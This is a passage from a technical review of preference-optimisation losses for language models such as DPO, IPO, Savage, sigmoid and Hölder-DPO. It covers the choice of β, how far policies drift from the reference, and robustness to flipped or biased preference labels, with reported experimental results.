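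Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and IPO can produce policies with infinite KL divergence from the reference policy when the data cover the possible responses only partly. A guarantee that such methods reach the optimal policy requires a constant that bounds π(y)/π_ref(y) for every policy and every response, which means the reference policy must give every response at least some minimum probability. A language model has so many possible responses that this constant, though it exists, is far too large to be useful. RLHF needs a weaker condition because it samples from the policy during training and penalises the divergence measured on those samples.

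Song and colleagues propose a remedy called HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), which keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On a summarisation task, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO.

In practice the dataset penalty gives some control over drift, at least near the reference policy. Tang and colleagues measured the penalty and the KL divergence while training summarisation models. With a large β the two rose and fell together, but with a small β the penalty grew quickly and their relationship weakened. Where they were most closely related, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from 0.03 to 3.2. Both ranges span a factor of about 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying far more, which is true in absolute terms.

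### The GPO experiments of 2024

Tang and colleagues tested how the losses trade quality against drift. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to compare summaries and used it to relabel a summarisation dataset. They then trained 110-million-parameter policies on the new labels, using six losses: logistic, squared, hinge, exponential, truncated squared and Savage. For each loss, they tried a range of β values and two learning rates. They saved the policy every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000, and used the same 11-billion-parameter model to compare its summaries with those of a fixed strong policy.

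As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell, because the policies eventually moved too far from the reference policy. All six losses, including the Savage loss, the only bounded one tested, produced similar curves that peaked at similar win rates and KL divergences.

The squared and truncated squared losses did best near β = 1, and the others mostly near β = 10. Tang and colleagues see this as confirmation that the losses differ in their natural strength of regularisation. In the expansion, the logistic and Savage losses need twice the squared loss's β to match it near the reference, which fits the direction of the difference but not its roughly tenfold size. The expansion predicts no difference for the exponential loss, which has κ = 1 like the squared loss.

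The losses' behaviour at positive margins explains the result better. At β = 10, the squared loss for a single label is smallest at ρ = 0.1, which leaves the policy little room to improve. The logistic and exponential losses are still decreasing at a margin of 5, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

At small β, the median KL divergence was nearly the same for all six losses. One would expect this if the margins stayed close to zero, because every loss is almost linear there and they differ only in slope. At large β, the policy stayed closest to the reference with the squared losses, drifted further with the hinge loss, and drifted furthest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

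The best values of β did not carry over to a second experiment, in which Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peak results were again similar. The first experiment therefore supports the claim that a suitable β makes the losses similar, but its best values of β cannot be relied on for other data.

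### Comparisons that tune β for each loss

A fair comparison has to tune the learning rate as well, because β also changes the size of the updates. In DPO, the push on a log-ratio difference is βσ(−βρ). Kruzhilov supposes that training effectively stops when this push falls below some small tolerance ε. A pair then ends at

ρ = (1/β) · log(β/ε − 1)

which is largest at β ≈ 4.6ε. Below β = 2ε the push is too weak from the start, and the policy never leaves the reference. Lowering β therefore increases drift only up to a point.

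Kruzhilov found this pattern when training Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence per token was close to zero at the smallest values of β, 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale each update, hide much of the effect unless β is very small.

Training runs with similar loss values can drift from the reference policy by very different amounts. In another experiment, Kruzhilov doubled β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points.

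The size of the initial gradient can differ greatly between losses. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the margin ρ starts at a magnitude of 0.005 in DPO and 100 in IPO's original form, (ρ − 1/(2τ))². If both were trained by plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, differences in the results would reflect step size more than loss shape.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, avoided most of these problems. They tried at least six values of β for each method and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The table shows the best results for DPO and IPO, with IPO's β converted to match the form (βρ − 1)².

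| Model and test | DPO win rate | IPO win rate | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 28.2% | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The largest gap between two scores is 1.4 points, and each of those scores has a standard error of about 0.8. IPO needed a smaller β than DPO in all three cases, as the expansion predicts, but the grid of β values was too coarse to test the predicted factor of two.

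Changing β had a larger effect than switching between DPO and IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to ORPO and ASFT, which had originally lacked one. Tuning it raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 points with ASFT. Methods that compare the two responses in a pair averaged 5.1 points more on this test than methods that score each response separately, which is also a larger gap than the one between DPO and IPO.

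This study confirms that β matters more than shape, but only for the logistic and squared losses. It did not include the hinge, exponential or Savage loss. Its closest method to a bounded loss was APO-Zero, which applies a sigmoid loss to each response's log-ratio separately. APO-Zero won 23.2 per cent of comparisons with the 8B model, the same as two unbounded methods that also score responses separately. A ceiling on the loss therefore made no visible difference in this comparison, but the methods' formulas also differed in other ways.

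The best values of β may explain why the loss shape had so little influence. At β = 0.003, a margin of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of about 333. Unless training moves the policy that far, DPO operates where its loss is nearly linear, and the learning rate and number of steps are the main limits on drift.

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, observed something similar in a half-billion-parameter model. They applied a hinge to each response's log-ratio. At β = 0.1, few examples reached the point where the hinge switches off, so it behaved like the smooth loss it replaced. At β = 1 or more, so many passed that point early that training stalled. DPO had a win rate of 34.4 per cent and its hinge version 34.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. They count this as a win for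 the hinge, but the difference is well within the noise.

Shape may still matter, as the gaps between DPO, IPO and the hinge in the RePO experiments suggest.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, isolate the effect of shape more cleanly, with losses that have the same best margin as DPO for every η between 0 and 1. One family has a gradient weight proportional to

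e^(−(λ+1)u) + e^(λu)

for an adjustable constant λ. Every member has κ = ½, so near the reference policy all of them match DPO. If λ is positive, however, the weight rises again at large positive margins, and on a unanimous pair the loss pushes harder the further the policy has moved.

When Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues, several of their losses gave both a higher win rate and more varied responses than DPO, although one would expect such losses to make the policy more deterministic. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the family has two settings that DPO lacks, λ and an overall scale. The best margin and the curvature at zero cannot explain the gain, because both are the same in DPO.

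## Noisy preference labels

So far η has described honest disagreement between raters, but real datasets also contain mistakes, such as a misread response or a click on the wrong button. *ROPO* cites studies that put the share of noisy labels at 20 to 40 per cent. Such labels can have very negative margins, where bounded and unbounded losses differ most.

### What random flips do to the best margin

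The simplest noise model reverses each label with the same probability ε, which is below ½. The recorded label then favours y_1 with probability

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

which rearranges to 2q − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1). The majority's lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε but keeps its sign. If a policy can set every margin freely, any calibrated loss therefore still ranks the pair correctly.

Label noise does change the size of the best margin, which for DPO becomes log(q/(1 − q)), as Qu and colleagues note. With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, q is 0.66 and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by about 760 instead of 3.5 billion. The margin loses a larger share of its size when the preference is stronger. At this flip rate, it keeps 40 per cent of its size when η = 0.6, but only 18 per cent when η = 0.99. Even on a unanimous pair, the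 best margin is only log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Because the shrinkage is uneven, flipped labels also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. On clean labels, DPO's best margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, so the first two sum to the third. Flipping 30 per cent of the labels changes the margins to 0.37, 0.37 and 0.63. The first two now sum to 0.74, so no set of scores can produce all three.

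IPO fares better in this respect. Its best margin is 2q − 1, so every margin shrinks by the same factor, and its conditional risk is, up to a constant,

(βρ − (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1))² = (1 − 2ε)² · (βρ/(1 − 2ε) − (2η − 1))²

Flipping labels at random with probability ε therefore has the same effect on IPO's minimiser as raising β to β/(1 − 2ε), whatever the network's capacity. With enough data, a developer could undo the effect of 30 per cent flips by multiplying β by 0.4.

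### A symmetric loss keeps its minimiser

With a symmetric loss, no adjustment is necessary. Since ℓ(−u) = K − ℓ(u), the expected loss on a label with margin u, once a flip may have reversed it, is

(1 − ε)ℓ(u) + ε(K − ℓ(u)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(u) + εK

Averaging over all pairs and labels gives, for every policy π,

R_noisy(π) = (1 − 2ε) · R(π) + εK

With a symmetric loss, if one policy has lower risk than another on clean labels, it also has lower risk on noisy ones. Clean and noisy labels therefore give the same minimiser in any set of policies, including one that cannot fit every pair. This is the advantage of symmetric losses over other calibrated losses, which also keep the right order when each margin can be chosen freely. Brendan van Rooyen, Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson proved the theorem for classification in 2015, and Nishimori and colleagues extended it to preference pairs.

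Noise still makes learning harder because it shrinks the average gradient by the factor 1 − 2ε, without changing its direction, while the variation between individual pairs does not shrink with it. When 40 per cent of labels are flipped, the factor is 0.2, so a developer needs roughly 25 times as many pairs for the same precision as with clean labels.

Most convex losses have no such guarantee. In 2010, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed that for a broad class of them, there is data that a linear classifier can label perfectly, but once labels are randomly flipped, the classifier that minimises the loss is no more accurate than random guessing. Their result does not apply to the unhinged loss, 1 − u, because it has no lower bound.

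Suppose a small preference dataset has four unanimous pairs, and a model with two parameters, s and t, gives one pair a margin of 20s, two pairs a margin of s − t and the last a margin of s + 5t. Any positive s with t = 0 ranks all four correctly, and on clean labels the logistic and sigmoid losses both approach zero only when all four margins grow without bound. When 30 per cent of the labels are flipped, the logistic loss is lowest near s = 0.05 and t = 0.08. The margins are then 0.97, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.47, so the model ranks the middle two pairs wrongly. This happens because the logistic loss on the first pair alone is lowest at a margin of 0.85, which keeps s small, and a positive t reduces the loss on the last pair more than it increases the loss on the middle two. With the same flips, the sigmoid loss still approaches its lowest value only when all four margins grow without bound.

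A loss can have a poor minimiser even if flipping labels doesn't change it. On these four pairs, IPO ranks the middle two wrongly with or without flips.

### Errors that favour one side

Raters may also make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Nishimori and colleagues allow one flip rate when the first-listed response is better and another when the second is better. Swapping the order of the responses leaves the loss unchanged, so one can swap each pair with probability ½, which makes the average flip rate the same in both cases. In their illustration, the first response is better in 80 per cent of pairs, and all of those labels are correct, but errors flip half of the labels for the other 20 per cent. After the random swaps, the common flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent.

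This argument covers a rater who tends to pick whichever response appears first, as long as the order is random. It does not cover a rater who favours GPT-4's responses over a weaker model's regardless of quality, which is the case Nishimori and colleagues use as motivation. Suppose GPT-4's response always comes first, and errors reverse 40 per cent of the labels against it but none of those in its favour. If 40 per cent of raters really prefer GPT-4's response on some pair, the recorded share is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 64 per cent. The recorded majority now wrongly favours GPT-4's response, and swapping the responses cannot correct this, because the swap equalises flip rates only on average over the dataset. The symmetry theorem needs the same rate on every pair.

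### Label smoothing, rDPO and ROPO

Other methods modify the logistic loss. The DPO loss is L(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), which satisfies L(−u) = L(u) + u.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, so the loss is (1 − ε)L(u) + εL(−u) = L(u) + εu. Robust DPO (rDPO), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, uses a loss whose average over the random label flips equals the clean DPO loss. This loss is [(1 − ε)L(u) − εL(−u)]/(1 − 2ε), which simplifies to L(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε). The linear terms have opposite signs, so cDPO subtracts a constant from DPO's gradient weight, while rDPO adds one.

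The table assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. The last column gives the best margin for η = 0.9 after 30 per cent of the labels are flipped.

| Method | Gradient weight | Limit as u → −∞ | Limit for ε = 0.3 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−u) | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| cDPO | σ(−u) − ε | 1 − ε | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| rDPO | σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 1.75 | 2.20 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−u)(1 + ασ(u)) | 4α/(1 + α)² | 0.25 | 2.66 |
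| Sigmoid | σ(u)σ(−u) | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

cDPO does not undo the noise. The flips have already reduced the best margin to 0.66, and smoothing reduces it again to 0.26. What it does offer is a finite target on a pair with a single label, log((1 − ε)/ε) ≈ 0.85, which limits memorisation.

rDPO restores the clean target of 2.20 on average but makes memorisation worse. Its weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε) = 0.75, even at large positive margins, so a network that can fit each label separately keeps pushing every margin outwards, including those of the mistaken labels. A very negative margin also gets 1.75 times the weight that DPO would give it.

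ROPO's mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses reduces the weight of a badly misranked pair to about a quarter of the maximum when α = 14, the value used in its main experiments. Since the mixture is not symmetric, label flips still change the margin that minimises its conditional risk. For η = 0.9, this margin falls from 4.79 to 2.66.

The full method also filters out the pairs with the highest losses and generates new responses to replace some of the lost data. An ablation in *ROPO* isolates the loss. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on UltraFeedback, had these win rates:

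| Training | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

ROPO beats DPO by 5 points when 40 per cent of the preference labels are flipped, and its loss alone accounts for 3.7 of those points. The loss alone trails DPO when no flips are added, but that DPO score comes from a published model rather than a matched training run.

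### SymPO on images and on language models

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured how often it identified the larger digit in new pairs.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
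| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

When 40 per cent of the labels are flipped, the ramp and sigmoid losses beat the logistic and hinge losses by more than 10 points. They also do slightly better with no added flips, partly because the experiment draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so about 9 per cent of them contradict the order of the digits before any are flipped.

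The symmetry theorem explains only part of this. If the network could set all margins freely and had unlimited data, the logistic loss would also order pairs correctly at 40 per cent flips. Its accuracy probably fell to 58 per cent because the network memorised labels, having seen each one 100 times. The unhinged loss has the same guarantee as the ramp and sigmoid losses and loses the least accuracy between no flips and 40 per cent, but it starts much lower. It gives every pair the same weight whatever the margin, whereas the ramp and sigmoid losses give less weight to pairs with margins far from zero. This reduction in weight seems to matter at least as much as symmetry.

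The second experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, for one epoch each. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates averaged over ten random seeds.

| Data and added flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, none | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
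| Anthropic, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Anthropic, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Anthropic, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, none | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

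The sigmoid loss beats DPO at every flip rate, and its lead grows with the flip rate, from 1.3 to 2.5 points on the Anthropic data and from 3.0 to 5.2 points on UltraFeedback. On both datasets, more than half of the lead at the highest flip rate is already present without added label flips.

The sigmoid loss may have beaten DPO even with no added flips because the original data were already noisy. If 25 per cent of the original labels were wrong, the rows with no added flips would show performance at 25 per cent noise, and adding 40 per cent flips would multiply the majority's lead by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Another possible reason is that the sigmoid loss moved the policy further from the reference policy. Every method used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, but DPO penalises leaving the reference policy and the sigmoid loss does not, so DPO with a smaller β might have caught up. Nishimori and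 colleagues did not tune β for each loss, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. The growth of the sigmoid loss's advantage with the flip rate is better evidence of robustness than the advantage itself.

The rDPO column needs some caution because the rDPO loss printed in the paper's appendix adds the two logistic losses, whereas the correct formula subtracts the second. The printed loss is a rescaled cDPO loss. If the code had the same error, the column would contain no results for rDPO.

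### Influence functions and Hölder-DPO

Robust statistics has a standard tool for measuring the damage done by a few bad data points. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the loss when a share ε of the data consists of flipped pairs. They satisfy

(1 − ε)G(θ) + εG_flip(θ) = 0

where G and G_flip are the average gradients on clean and flipped pairs. Differentiating at ε = 0, where G is zero, gives the influence function:

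dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · G_flip

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. A flipped pair therefore moves the trained parameters in proportion to its gradient. If the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded and the gradient weight tends to zero as the margin becomes very negative, the pair's influence also tends to zero. This is called the redescending property.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use this tool to compare versions of DPO. They conclude that no existing alignment method is redescending, and propose one that is, Hölder-DPO. With p = σ(u) and a positive constant γ, it minimises the average of

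γp^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)p^γ

The claim about existing methods is too broad, because Fujisawa and colleagues examined only DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO (which is based on distributionally robust optimisation). In their influence function for Hölder-DPO, the factor that suppresses flipped pairs is p^γ(1 − p). At γ = 1 this becomes p(1 − p), which is the gradient weight of the sigmoid loss in SymPO. Their training loss at γ = 1 is p² − 2p = (1 − p)² − 1, which is the Savage loss minus a constant. Tang and colleagues had already tested the Savage loss in 2024.

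Dr. DPO seems to be redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues list it as non-redescending. They give its objective as −β′ log E[σ(u)^(1/β′)], where β′ is a second temperature. The gradient of this objective weights each pair in proportion to σ(u)^(1/β′) · σ(−u), which goes to zero as u goes to −∞.

The redescending property also guarantees less than they suggest. They argue that a truly robust objective should give the same parameters even under severe noise. The Savage loss is redescending but doesn't meet that standard. Because it is also proper, random label flips move its best margin from 2.20 to 0.66, the same shift as for DPO. Flipped labels on ordinary pairs have only moderately negative margins, where a redescending weight is still far from zero.

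Hölder-DPO can avoid this shift at other values of γ. Differentiating its loss gives the weight

w(u) = γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)²

and balancing the two labels gives a best margin of log(q/(1 − q))/(2 − γ) for γ < 2. At γ = 2, the default, the weight 6p²(1 − p)² is the same at u and −u, and the loss is symmetric. The theorem about random flips then applies in full, and the best margin is infinite whenever there is a majority, as with the sigmoid loss. For γ > 2, a margin that starts at zero still moves towards the majority's choice, but a margin that is already negative enough moves further in the wrong direction.

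This derivation uses the loss that is minimised in training. In their theoretical analysis, Fujisawa and colleagues use a slightly different objective, which replaces the average of p^(1+γ) over the training data with an integral over all possible pairs. They acknowledge that their approximation of the integral is coarse.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they knew which labels they had flipped. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate from 10 to 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, its reward was 0.90 with γ = 1, 0.94 with γ = 2 and 0.96 with γ = 6. The gain from γ = 1 to γ = 2 fits the argument that symmetry helps beyond the effect of redescending gradients, but it comes from a single task.

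They also trained two larger models on multilingual conversations with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Method | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO can also search for mislabelled pairs. If the objective ignores the flipped labels, the trained model should match only the clean share of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scaling factor to the model, solve for its best value and use it to estimate the share of flipped pairs. They then mark that share of the pairs, choosing those with the lowest σ(u), as mislabelled. In the film-review task, the estimate was accurate up to 20 per cent flips. At a true rate of 40 per cent and γ = 2, the estimate was only 24 per cent, but 93 per cent of the marked pairs were flipped.

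Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to estimate that about 25 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's original dialogue data were wrong. When they removed the suspicious pairs, ordinary DPO on the remaining data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. A robust loss may therefore be more useful for cleaning a dataset than for the final round of training.

The estimate of 25 per cent does not separate mistakes from disagreement. Labels alone cannot separate them, because η = 0.9 with 30 per cent flips and η = 0.66 with no flips give the same q. The method assumes that flipped labels are nearly impossible under the correct model, which means assuming that careful raters almost always agree. In many of the pairs it removed, both responses complied with a harmful request, so raters may have had no clear reason to choose either. Fujisawa and colleagues themselves warn against treating minority opinions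 as noise where people legitimately differ.

### A bounded loss that corrects for known flips

rDPO restores the clean target but has a large gradient weight at very negative margins. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, achieve the first without the second. Let z be +1 if the recorded label favours y_1 and −1 otherwise, and let c = 1/(1 − 2ε). Their loss is

(2σ(u) − 1 − cz)²

where u is the margin of y_1 over y_2. Because flips shrink the average of z to (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1), the average of cz is 2η − 1, and the loss is lowest at σ(u) = η. With η = 0.9 and 30 per cent flips, the best margin is again 2.20. The gradient weight for a label that favours y_1 is 4p(1 − p)(c + 1 − 2p), with p = σ(u), which vanishes as u goes to −∞. Correcting the target therefore does not require giving up redescending gradients, provided that the developer knows the flip rate.

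When no labels are flipped, c = 1 and the loss is four times the Savage loss. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as the first to use this squared error on probabilities for alignment, although they list the Savage loss among earlier proposals. They also change the margin by adding the ratio π/π_ref to its logarithm. The ratio grows much faster than its logarithm, so the policy can reach a given margin with less drift from the reference policy.

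A known flip rate is a realistic assumption when a developer protects raters' privacy by reversing some labels at random before storing them, so that no single record reveals what a rater chose.

Their main theorem also allows a share a of labels to come from any distribution at all, including one that depends on the pair. It bounds how far the trained policy's average true reward can fall below that of a chosen comparison policy. When the arbitrary errors occur before the privacy flips, the gap is at most of the order of

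M · (c · √(log N / n) + √a)

where n is the number of pairs, N is the number of candidate policies and M depends on the rewards and on how well the reference policy covers the comparison policy. For random flips alone, a is zero and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the guarantee for rDPO, which shrinks only like n^(−1/4) in linear models and does not reach zero in general ones. If the arbitrary errors occur after the privacy flips, the correction magnifies them, and √a becomes √(ca).

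The proof relies on the loss being bounded, but M contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 this factor is already about 22,000, so the theorem shows how the error scales but not how large it will be in practice.

### Learning which labels to trust

Two methods from 2026 adjust the influence of individual labels or tokens during training. Qu and colleagues multiply the DPO loss on each pair by a weight from a small second network. If labels for y_1 have weight g₊ and labels for y_2 have weight g₋, the best margin is

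log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₊/g₋)

so the right ratio of weights recovers the clean target. In the running example, the ratio would have to be 4.6. Nobody knows η in practice, so their method, PACMR-DPO, trains the second network on a consistency test. It translates a prompt from English into Chinese and back, and rewards weights that lead the policy to the same preference for both versions of the prompt.

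The experiments used Llama 2 7B models trained with flipped labels, and GPT-5.1 compared each model's output with that of a model trained with ordinary DPO. A score of 1 in the table means the method won as often as it lost, and 2 would mean it won every time.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
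| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weight σ(u) | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

The experiment with the fixed weight σ(u) in effect tests the sigmoid loss, because the update rule treats the weight as a constant. The fixed weight beat DPO in all six settings and came close to the learned weights in most of them. Its scores are very close to those of Dr. DPO, whose gradient has the same shape when β′ = 1. The low scores of cDPO and IPO are consistent with their small targets (0.26 and 0.32 in the running example, against 0.66 for DPO), but a smaller target also means less movement at a given β. As noise increased, the learned weights became much worse at distinguishing correct labels from flipped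 ones. On dialogue with 40 per cent of labels flipped, they averaged 0.52 for correct labels and 0.50 for flipped ones.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens, because a rejected response can contain sound reasoning and a preferred one can contain errors. At each position it compares the two responses' tokens by the rank of their probabilities within the training batch, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight is 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · d), where d is the rejected token's rank minus the preferred token's. A position therefore counts for less when the policy gives the rejected token a much higher probability than the preferred one.

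With 40 per cent of preference labels flipped in Anthropic's data, PORT had a win rate of 65.9 per cent and DPO 53.4 per cent. Part of this gain may be unrelated to noise. PORT's weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so they never reduce a token's influence below its level in DPO, and their overall effect resembles that of multiplying β by about 1.5. PORT also applies the weights inside an ordinary DPO or IPO loss, so it does not make the gradient redescending.

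### When errors depend on the pair

Most of the guarantees above assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In practice raters make more mistakes on similar responses than on very different ones, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. If the flip rate is ε(y_1, y_2), the noisy risk of a symmetric loss on a pair becomes

(1 − 2ε(y_1, y_2)) · C(η, u) + a constant

so each pair has its own factor. As long as every flip rate is below ½, the best margin on each pair alone keeps its sign. But a policy that must trade pairs off against each other now gives less weight to those with noisier labels, and its minimiser can change. It stays the same if some policy in the class can rank every pair correctly with arbitrarily large margins and the clean preferences are unanimous, since the loss can then approach its minimum on all pairs together.

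Which loss works best depends on the kind of labelling error. Suppose raters choose the better response with probability σ(k · (r(y_w) − r(y_l))), where r is the true reward and k is below 1, so that mistakes concentrate on close pairs. DPO's best margin is then k times the reward difference on every pair. The margins still add up along a chain of responses, and a developer could restore their full effect by multiplying β by k. This noise is easier to correct than uniform flips for DPO, but harder for IPO.

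Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on Anthropic's data at the same nominal level of 40 per cent:

| Method | Uniform flips | Flips that depend on the reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

The robust methods lost more than 3 points when the labelling errors depended on the pair, while DPO's result hardly changed. Mislabelled close pairs have margins near zero, where they look like correctly labelled pairs and the sigmoid loss gives them the most weight.

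Systematic bias is worse than random label noise. If most raters favour the longer of two responses even when it is less accurate, the flip rate on such pairs exceeds ½ and most of their labels are wrong. A calibrated loss will then learn the bias, and a symmetric or redescending one may give even less weight to the few correct labels that contradict it.

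## Models that cannot fit every pair

Calibration is defined by comparing the possible margins on one pair, as though the model could set each pair's margin independently. A network cannot do this because each parameter update changes the margins on many pairs. If the policy class is too limited to fit every pair, the policy with the lowest surrogate risk may rank fewer pairs correctly than another policy in the class, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

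### Two pairs and one parameter

Suppose two pairs are equally frequent, and a model with one parameter, t, gives the first pair a margin of 3t and the second a margin of −t. In the first pair, 70 per cent of raters prefer the first response, and in the second, 95 per cent do. Both margins should be positive to match the majority, but the model can make only one of them positive. A negative t is better because it contradicts (0.70 + 0.05)/2 = 37.5 per cent of the labels, whereas a positive t contradicts 62.5 per cent.

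| Loss | Best t | Lowest risk in the class | Average of the lowest risks on each pair | Difference | Labels contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | any t < 0 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 37.5% |
| Hinge | 0.33 | 0.950 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 62.5% |
| Logistic | 0.06 | 0.691 | 0.405 | 0.286 | 62.5% |
| Sigmoid | −∞ | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 37.5% |

Minimising the hinge or logistic loss moves t in the wrong direction, though by different amounts, and so would minimising any other convex calibrated loss. The slope of the average risk at t = 0 is 0.15ℓ′(0), which is negative, because the first pair's margin changes three times as fast with t as the second's, and this outweighs the second pair's larger majority. The sigmoid loss has the right minimiser, but the slope at t = 0 is also negative, so gradient descent from there would miss it and settle near t = 0.39, at a risk of 0.49.

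The column of differences shows the minimisability gap, which is the lowest average risk that a single model in the class can reach, minus the average of the lowest conditional risks reachable when each pair can have its own model from the class. The gap depends on the loss, the class and the data. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the gap is zero for the class of all functions and never exceeds the approximation error, which is the lowest average risk within the class minus the lowest average risk over all functions.

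A consistency bound for a given class has the form

excess ranking error + ranking gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk + surrogate gap)

where each excess is now relative to the best model in the class and Γ is a non-decreasing function. For the hinge loss in the example, Γ(z) = z is valid. After perfect training, the excess surrogate risk is zero and the bound becomes 0.25 + 0.20 ≤ 0 + 0.60. It holds, but it would still hold if the excess ranking error were 0.40. Zhong prefers such bounds to guarantees for all functions, partly because earlier work found cases in which a loss without the general guarantee did better on a restricted class.

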